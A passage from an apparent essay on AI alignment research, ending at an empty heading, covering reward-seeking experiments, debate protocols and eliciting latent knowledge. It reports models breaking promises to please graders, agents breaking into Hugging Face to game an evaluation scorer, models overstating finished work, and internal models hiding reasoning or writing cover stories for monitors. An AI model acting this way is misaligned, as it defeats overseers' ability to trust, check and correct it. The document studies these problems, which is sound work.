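"Catastrophic Goodhart" also reports a search for extreme scores in existing reward models, which found tails consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about the models tested, but according to the paper, heavy tails are common in other fields and may occur in future sources of reward. Reward from software the agent can access is an obvious candidate, because one successful act of tampering could produce an error far larger than any in ordinary use. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing, but the result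 would be a disaster if the answers with the largest errors were also harmful.

### Agents that pursue the grader

The language models in these experiments probably had no concept of a grader, but more recent models often do. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read models' written reasoning and found that they cheated despite knowing that this went against users' intentions.

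A reward-seeking model chooses actions because it expects the grader to reward them, regardless of what the user or developer wants. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model does the same thing as a model that cares about the developers' intentions. The test results are then equally likely from either model (a likelihood ratio of one).

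In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sided with its grader or with another party by changing what it believed each wanted. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the two wanted opposite things. In one set, OpenAI's code grader rewarded double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. In a matching set, they swapped the preferences. They then trained one copy of the tested model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copy trained on the first set used double quotation marks more than the other copy did, the model was siding with the grader.

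Each part of the design rules out an alternative explanation. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no example of AI behaviour to copy. The other party had to want the opposite because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it. The researchers used training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and then wrote the code in the users' style.

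Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They set up conflicts over three matters of coding style between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints favored the grader more over each of the others. Behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

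Another experiment tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
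|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept the promise in both conditions, and a model that did what the leadership wanted would have kept it in the first. The late checkpoint's behaviour is therefore much more likely if it was seeking reward. Someone who had seen only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

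Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that rewarded tampering with the tests of their code. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. None of the documents mentioned tampering, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than tampering with tests.

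The upward trend comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and it was weak or uncertain in some of them. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, but it is weaker than it might be, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they say that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

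The experiment shows that a carefully designed test can reveal something about a model's goals without a theory of agency. But the test depends on the model believing the documents. A more capable model might notice the planted beliefs and hide its preferences, so the test could become least reliable near the capability threshold.

### Why training might produce reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that the outcome depends on how likely each pattern was at the start. A coding agent might score well through a habit that suits one kind of task, or by working out what the grader checks and supplying it. The second pattern may be rarer at first, but it works on every task where the agent can guess what the grader checks.

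Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) puts this kind of reasoning into mathematical form and gives a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

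A calculation much simpler than their framework shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that worked in it by 1.01. Each environment has its own narrow trick, which works only there. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. After 1,000 rounds, reward-seeking has grown about 21,000-fold. If there is only one environment, its trick has grown equally and keeps its lead. With two environments, each trick gets 500 rounds, grows 145-fold and still has about seven times the weight of reward-seeking. With four, each trick gets 250 rounds and grows only 12-fold, so reward-seeking overtakes it.

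An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. No matter how rare reward-seeking is at the start in that model, enough variety lets it dominate by the end.

When a model has learned a bad habit that happens to earn reward, developers usually add training tasks on which the habit fails. If the prediction is right, this does not help against reward-seeking when the model can infer what each new grader rewards, because reward-seeking then earns full marks on the new tasks too. A model could still infer wrongly. OpenAI describes cases in which a model can recognise that it is in an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that the rewarded behaviour is to follow every instruction, however dangerous. Further training would correct the mistake but might not change the motive to seek reward.

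### What OpenAI's agents seemed to want

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, and METR published their findings in August. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's reconstruction was that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

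We would expect this of reward-seeking agents. An agent that wanted only to do the assigned work, or only to damage Hugging Face, would have had much less reason to study the scorer. But we cannot tell from the incident whether the agents valued the score itself or wanted it for some further purpose. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so we should treat the agents' records of their own reasons with some caution. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but they were in contact with one another, so they are not 700 independent observations. The incident is strong evidence that agents can go to great lengths over a score, but only weak evidence about how often they would.

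### When errors in the objective become targets

If Turner is right that rewards only shape an agent, the research agent might learn to care about sound methods even from a flawed panel's rewards. It would then report a hidden flaw in its own proposal, and the panel's blind spots would do limited harm.

If training produces a reward-seeking agent instead, the agent has no reason to report the flaw. It does what it expects the panel to approve, even where the panel misjudges what is sound. It may also look for such misjudgments, since a persuasive error can be easier to produce than a working method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a proxy's errors did harm only as fast as sampling or training happened to find them. A reward-seeking agent can use everything it knows about its judges to find errors, including ones that never came up in training.

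In this case the agent pursues roughly the objective that its training specified, so distinguishing inner from outer alignment offers little reassurance. Whether the agent is aligned depends on whether that objective is right.

This is the background to the warning of an AI takeover that Christiano gave in his Toronto lecture of November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The o3 experiments and the July incident support that account, but they offer less support for the step from there to a takeover. A model that seeks full marks on one programming task has little reason to seek power over the world, unless it also seeks high scores far into the future or finds that controlling its graders is the surest way to get a high score.

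The best reply to Christiano is that developers decide what to reward, and that good behaviour may spread beyond the training tasks as bad behaviour does. Before his lecture, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility, and the models improved on many alignment benchmarks. Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, studied checkpoints that had received no safety training, so their 87% is not an estimate for the models companies release.

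The reply would be stronger if the benchmarks could reliably distinguish a model that became more truthful from one that learned what graders of truthfulness reward. They can to some extent now, because a reward-seeking model that wrongly predicts what its grader rewards, like the ones OpenAI describes, will fail. As models get better at predicting this, fewer will fail this way, and the likelihood ratio for a good result will fall towards one. Researchers could get better evidence by training a model as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, teaching one copy that its grader now rewards deception, and testing whether that copy still tells the truth.

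## What the good behaviour of present language models shows

Companies have sold language models to the public for several years, and the models mostly do what people ask. Some researchers take this record as a reason to expect that more capable systems will be aligned too. They don't rely on a theory of agency, but they assume that the record is evidence about systems nobody has tested yet.

### A model that can state what people value

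In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had made the supposedly hard problem of value identification look much easier. People at MIRI used this term for the problem of specifying a function that scores outcomes as people would and that a machine could safely maximise.

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes why this once looked so difficult. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to get further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wisher could add that she must survive, and then that she must not be badly burned, but would always leave something out. Soares told a similar story about Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

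GPT-4 does not behave like the genie or the broom. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected that developers could use a slightly later model's verdicts as an adequate "human value function". He distinguished such a model from one that merely understands human values, which might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

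Yudkowsky and Soares replied that they had never doubted that a capable AI would understand what people value. They said the hard part was getting those values into its preferences, and that the complexity of the values made this harder. Yudkowsky compared progress on that understanding to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) still maintains that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

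Barnett answered that he had conceded this point from the start. MIRI's researchers had described two hard problems, specifying the right function and making an AI care about it, and he was claiming progress only on the first. A year later he said that many people who worried about AI around 2015 had expected a machine to follow its assigned goal to an absurd literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

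Barnett seems largely right about the history, since Soares said in a 2017 talk that a serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct". But outer alignment depends on what would happen if a capable system pursued the model's verdicts, and Soares's reply on this point is better. He said the hard part was finding concepts that remain worth pursuing under strong optimisation, and that answering moral questions as well as a person does not achieve this.

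Suppose a laboratory has a model rate plans and adopts the one with the highest rating. One plan in 100,000 is disastrous but gets a perfect score, because its flaw would escape any judge of ordinary human ability, and no sound plan scores as high. If the laboratory chooses from ten plans, the chance of a disaster is about one in 10,000. If it chooses from a million, about ten will be disastrous, and one of those will almost certainly be chosen. A judge that is adequate for ten plans can therefore be useless for a million, so how good the judge must be depends on how many plans the system will search. This counts against Barnett's view that it is unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement.

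The exchange therefore removes one reason to expect outer alignment to fail. Designers no longer have to list everything people care about, so they need not omit attributes that a maximiser would then sacrifice, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The exchange does not solve the problem of the research agent's panel, which approves of things it has misjudged.

One commenter pointed out that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Another replied that the stranger would be slower and less informed than the AI, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow all of its reasoning. This reply is fair and resembles Christiano's hope for a judge that improves along with the agent, but we would still need a reason to believe that the stronger judge's concept of "good" matches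 people's.

### Work that people can still check

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably rather see the future guided by the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection than by those a median human would reach, though he thought it a close call.

Hubinger remained worried because he thought the models had posed only the easy version of the problem. His colleague Chris Olah had drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famously hard question in computer science. If developers only had to train away faults they could detect, alignment would be at the steam-engine end, and Hubinger expected them to manage. But they would have much the same success with detectable faults if the whole problem were as hard as Apollo.

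Hubinger's evidence for outer alignment was that people could still read what a model had done and see whether it was wrong. Reviewers wanted a model's help with some transcripts, but only because they were long. His view of inner alignment was similar. Early in 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources, and he now compared those estimates with what had happened since.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in November 2025 |
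|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | Looks unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the world produces an agent with long-term goals of its own | 20–25% | Has hardly begun |

The misaligned characters were easy to detect because they stated their bad intentions in their visible reasoning, and testers could draw them out with invented scenarios. Hubinger thinks detection may not stay this easy. A weak model playing a misaligned AI borrows from fiction and resorts to blackmail. A stronger one could work out how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, and would be better at hiding its misalignment. He worries most about the last source in the table. Training a model to run a business profitably for years,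 for example, would reward it for acquiring resources and influence.

Jan Leike is more hopeful but accepts the same limit. In *Alignment is not solved*, the source of his "easy mode" remark, he recalls writing an internal memo early in 2025 about his fears of what more reinforcement learning would do, which "didn't age well". Anthropic audits its models by having one model prompt another in ways meant to elicit misbehaviour while a third judges the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4, released in May. A modest amount of new training data had also almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment.

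These results are good evidence of how well developers can correct faults they can see. Reinforcement learning might have created such faults faster than developers could remove them, but it did not. Leike reports much less progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research ideas are good, although his team worked on them for much of 2025. He expects that once people no longer understand a model's actions, developers will be raising its score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust.

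Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks that developers have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable and can keep up. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he counts it as very good news that alignment kept improving anyway, because models can monitor other models. This can be reconciled with Hubinger's view if people can check any one transcript but not all of them. The improvement Barak describes depends on the monitoring models being honest, and he warns that if models became schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, similarly finds that present methods of oversight largely work but rely on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

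### Poor conduct on tasks that are hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, disputes that present models behave well. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he described giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects with little supervision over a period of months. They often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down whatever they had skipped. For instance, when he gave Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted immediately that it had not.

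Having a second copy of the model review the work helped only partly. The reviewer believed some write-ups that overstated what the model had achieved, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it which kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated got less done but looked better, so the reviewer's ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. In Greenblatt's experience, the models were learning to make their work look good faster than they were learning to do it well.

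Greenblatt suspects that the models picked up habits that earned reward in training, mainly because graders misjudged work that was hard to check. He does not think the models have a secret plan. If he is right, these habits reflect a mild failure of outer alignment, and Hubinger was too quick to place the problem in the future. It can arise well below superhuman ability, wherever checking the work properly takes more effort than the graders put in. Greenblatt could still find the faults, however, because he put in that effort.

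Greenblatt used the models in an unusual way, and users who supervise them closely on ordinary programming tasks should see less of this behaviour. A laboratory employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" commented on his post, objecting to its mood but not to its particular claims. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what to call the models' behaviour than about what the models do. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that developers would greatly reduce the problem on tasks like his within a year, but he expected similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts find very difficult to judge, which would include the research agent's proposals.

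### The case for alignment by default

Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues from the record of present models that they learn what is good from human text and need only a little further training to act on it. He told the publication Transformer that a model trained on human data "understands human values fairly innately". Developers have since applied more and more reinforcement learning, and in his experience the models have only become better at following instructions.

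One objection is that current models behave well because they are too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide their intentions, and nobody reading their reasoning has found them scheming to take over the world. This is the best part of his case, because if he were wrong, people reading that reasoning would probably have found such scheming.

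David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more hopeful. He used to put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 40–50%, but in January 2026 he lowered it to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Current models were more aligned than he had expected, which made him optimistic about using them to oversee stronger ones.

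The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* traces Dalrymple's optimism to a philosophical claim that goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different minds would arrive at independently. Gabriel Alfour argued against this claim in a published dialogue with him. Dalrymple also expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes that the aligned ones will form a defensive coalition against them. His 5% is therefore an estimate for the world as a whole, and he could hold it while being much less confident in any particular system's objective.

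*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is sympathetic to this change of mood but finds its usual justification weak. Claude is nice and can do some moral philosophy, but that does not answer Hubinger's worry about training on long tasks. The post also points out that people trust current models mostly because the models couldn't seize power if they tried, so this trust should shrink as models become more capable.

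### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a sound system passes a safety test with probability 0.99. An unsound system that knows what the testers want passes with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio for a pass is

P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound) = 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

One pass therefore raises the probability that the system is sound from 50% to about 51%. A failure would be more informative, because the unsound system is five times as likely to fail as the sound one.

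Many small pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Sixty independent passes would multiply the odds that a system is sound by about 12, roughly the size of Dalrymple's change of mind, and a hundred would multiply them by 62. But an unsound system's passes are not independent, because they all result from its knowledge of what the testers want. Suppose 95% of unsound systems know this and pass every test, while the rest fail every test. An unsound system then has a 95% chance of passing a hundred tests, the same as its chance of passing one. If a sound system's failures also come from some lasting quirk, so that 99% of sound systems pass every test, a hundred passes are no stronger evidence than one.

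A perfect record could even count against a system. If sound systems accidentally fail one test in a hundred, with each failure independent of the others, only about 37% of them will pass a hundred tests. A system that knows what the testers want, and so never fails, is then more than twice as likely as a sound one to have a perfect record.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research behind it is correct, because people may misjudge how correlated the uncertainties are. AI systems that share weights and training data make this more likely. In Anthropic's audits, models both run the tests and judge the results, so a shared blind spot could affect every score.

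Passing a test is stronger evidence of alignment if a misaligned system would struggle to pass it. Anthropic found that one training dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have become worse. This result is better evidence than another high score, although it covers only the kinds of awareness Anthropic can measure.

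Reading a model's reasoning has also been a good test. A model that has to write its plans in plain words before acting on them will find it hard to scheme unnoticed, so an honest-looking record of reasoning could have a likelihood ratio well above one. The ratio falls as models learn to plan without writing everything down, or to write something misleading. Hubinger hopes that examining a network's internal workings will stay more reliable as models become more capable. A more capable model can fake good behaviour more convincingly in a test, but it is less clear that it can do so without thinking about the fact that it is faking.

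### Whether language models are the right systems to study

Thane Ruthenis argued in his late 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that language models' good behaviour has almost no bearing on the systems people fear. He wrote that the classic arguments concern machines that, like humans, can quietly plan how to bring about the outcomes they want. He agreed with optimists that language models lacked this ability and would stay safe even at a thousand times their size. He concluded that they were the wrong kind of system to learn from, much as studying gorillas' brains would not help someone win a philosophical argument with a human.

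Ruthenis also thought that the missing ability explained both why the models were safe and why they would never start new fields of science. Developers want systems that can do such work, so they will look for a way to remove the limit, which will also remove the safety. He imagined an optimist who correctly shows that current models are harmless, then makes what looks like a small change to the design and still believes the result is harmless.

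In the comments, Greenblatt objected that "nearly no data" was an overstatement. He accepted that the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about catastrophic misalignment in stronger systems, but argued that researchers can learn more from careful experiments, such as deliberately training a misaligned model and testing whether they can detect or correct it. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while still having to write out any serious planning in words. In that case, evidence from reading the reasoning of current models would also apply to very useful systems. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, but mostly stood by it.

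Another critic asked Ruthenis why future AI should resemble human beings. An analogy between two systems supports a prediction only if the same mechanism operates in both, and nobody has shown this for humans and future AI. In effect, Ruthenis dismisses the evidence from language models because of his own untested theory of what general intelligence must contain. He replied that his opponents also extrapolate, from language models instead of people, and that neither side has a proven theory. If that is right, the good behaviour of present language models deserves some weight, though less than optimists give it.

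Part of Ruthenis's forecast has since failed. He expected language models to make no stellar scientific discoveries, but Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Either such work never required the kind of planning Ruthenis had in mind, or the models have acquired it. The July break-in, in which agents cooperated for days over a score, suggests that they have acquired at least some of it. Today's systems are also much closer to the capability threshold than GPT-4 was, so both their good and their bad behaviour should now be treated as stronger evidence.

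### What people could still check in late 2026

Hubinger's assessment of November 2025 depended on people being able to review what models did. By September 2026 he was writing that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The investigators of the July break-in had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

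They could still understand individual records. One agent had noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its intended task, but it continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The difficulty was mostly the number of records, which Hubinger had not counted as the hard version of the problem. But a developer who has no time to look for a fault depends on another model's judgement almost as much as one who couldn't have understood the fault.

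The models' success in mathematics offers little reassurance about the research agent's proposals, because a computer can check a formal proof but the laboratory has no comparable way to check those proposals.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model in September, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The finding and the claim could both be true, because a model can score better than its predecessors on every alignment test and still be more dangerous if the tests have missed something.

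Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that if developers keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

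This testimony comes from unnamed employees, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it does not show how often the models misbehave. But these employees can see models that the public can't, and they have financial reasons to hope that their companies' products are safe. They would be less likely to have doubts if the unreleased models behaved as well as the released ones.

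The sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, Garriga-Alonso's best argument no longer applies to those models, because they may have plans that don't appear in their written reasoning. Somebody evidently caught these cases, so the developers can still detect some deception, but they don't know how many cases they missed.

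## Debate as a way to judge work that people cannot check

If a model can write a false explanation in place of its real reasoning, developers might try asking it directly whether anything is wrong with its work. They would first have to train it to answer truthfully, and human ratings are a poor way to do that on questions the raters get wrong.

### A model that knows more than its raters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but their forecasts still look good. The predictor could hardly forecast the picture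 so well without representing the tampering internally. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report information like this.

An obvious method is to attach a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor and train it on easy cases where people are sure what happened. One possible reporter, a "direct translator", puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Another, a "human simulator", predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People believe the truth in easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. But if the system finds a way of tampering that nobody would spot, the translator reports the tampering and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

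Mistakes by the raters make this worse. Suppose the laboratory's panel labels 10,000 questions about research proposals and gets 50 wrong. A translator would match 99.5% of the labels and a simulator would match them all, so training would favour the simulator. The laboratory would then have a model that scored perfectly but never mentioned a flaw the panel had missed.

Christiano discussed a possible remedy in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He proposed training a supervisor as a second output of the network that makes the plans, so that it could use whatever the planner had learned. Alfour asked how the supervisor could learn to judge plans far more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked in return why the planner should generalise to such plans if the supervisor, with the same data, did not. That is a fair reply, but it does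 not resolve ARC's problem, which is that the network might have information about a plan's consequences that the supervisor's answers do not reflect. Christiano said that his own work concentrated on this case.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the model an opponent that gains by exposing whatever the model hides. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards the winner.

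Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place, but with good players one line of argument is enough, because each picks the reply that most damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't evaluate professional moves can still count the score at the end. The proposal rests on their claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

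A debate can also settle a claim with too many parts for the judge to check. Suppose the research agent reports that a safeguard stopped 700 of 1,024 simulated attacks, when it really stopped 699, and the judge has time to examine only one attack. Alice, who defends the report, has to say how many attacks the safeguard stopped in each half of the 1,024. Her two figures must add up to 700, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then divides those 512 attacks in the same way, and they continue until a single attack is left after ten halvings. The judge examines it and finds that Alice's statement about it is false. If Alice had reported 699 and divided it truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to pick. A claim with a million parts would need only twenty halvings.

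Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how much a judge can decide in this way. They replace the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one system offers a solution for H to check, the class becomes NP. If two systems alternate for a polynomial number of moves, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

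∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on until H decides in her favour. Questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out perfect play in a version of Go with limited turns is one such problem.

The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. It does not address whether training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only", and their one experiment was small. In it, two programs debated by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

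*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a person could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

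### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the example of the attacks, Bob knew which half of the figures was false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems, and found that debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. A dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew to be wrong but whose error was very hard to locate.

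For example, let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. If Alice claims that x is prime, she can split this into two claims, that x has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If the range is halved ten times and he has to guess each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false claim. Otherwise the judge finds that Alice's last claim is true, and she wins.

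Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and give Alice no credit when Bob fails to find one. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build one of these arguments, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. The judge then sees a long argument in which one side says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere. Honest arguments can look the same, and in some of them the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps before the honest side could win.

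Experts often have knowledge, built from concepts and experience, that they can't explain to a layperson in a short chain of steps. The research agent might have learned from thousands of experiments that a certain kind of method fails, and still be unable to say which line of a proposal is wrong. Debate would not reveal that knowledge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can essentially trust a debate's outcome only when the debaters could verify it with their own computing resources.

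### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable he thinks each subclaim is, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down the same way, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge. She earns a reward when Bob's probabilities turn out to be wrong, or inconsistent from one round to the next, in the direction she predicted.

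If one of q subclaims is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true. Bob's estimate is then off by only 1/q, so Alice gains almost nothing and obfuscation no longer helps her.

Two results make this precise for a debate of d rounds. An honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy that Alice could use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing than she does and who ensures that

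Alice's average reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by being right.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose a claim rests on four true subclaims and fails if any one of them fails. The four errors could happen on separate occasions, so ρ is 4. If the claim survives any single failure, two subclaims have to fail together, and ρ is 2. An argument with five levels of such claims has 4⁵, or 1,024, basic parts. Training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. That is about 1,024 debates for the fragile argument, where ρ is 4, and 32 for the robust one, where ρ is 2. Picking subclaims at random would take about 1,024 in both cases,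 so the new protocol gains nothing for the fragile argument.

Prover-estimator debate suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support, where a sixth of all studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority. One bad step ruins a mathematical proof, so they suggest having debaters supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts. If the prover's argument is true but unstable, the prover still loses, which is safe but leaves the judge with no new information.

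This matters for the research agent because the claim that an alignment method will work on a system above the capability threshold looks much more like a proof than like a survey of drug trials. Overlooking one way the method could fail may be enough to make the claim wrong, so the argument has to cover them all. Independent lines of evidence, such as several safeguards that would each be sufficient, would make the argument more stable, but the laboratory would need to know that the safeguards fail independently.

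A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure for constructing Bob uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and it is an open question whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

### What experiments have found

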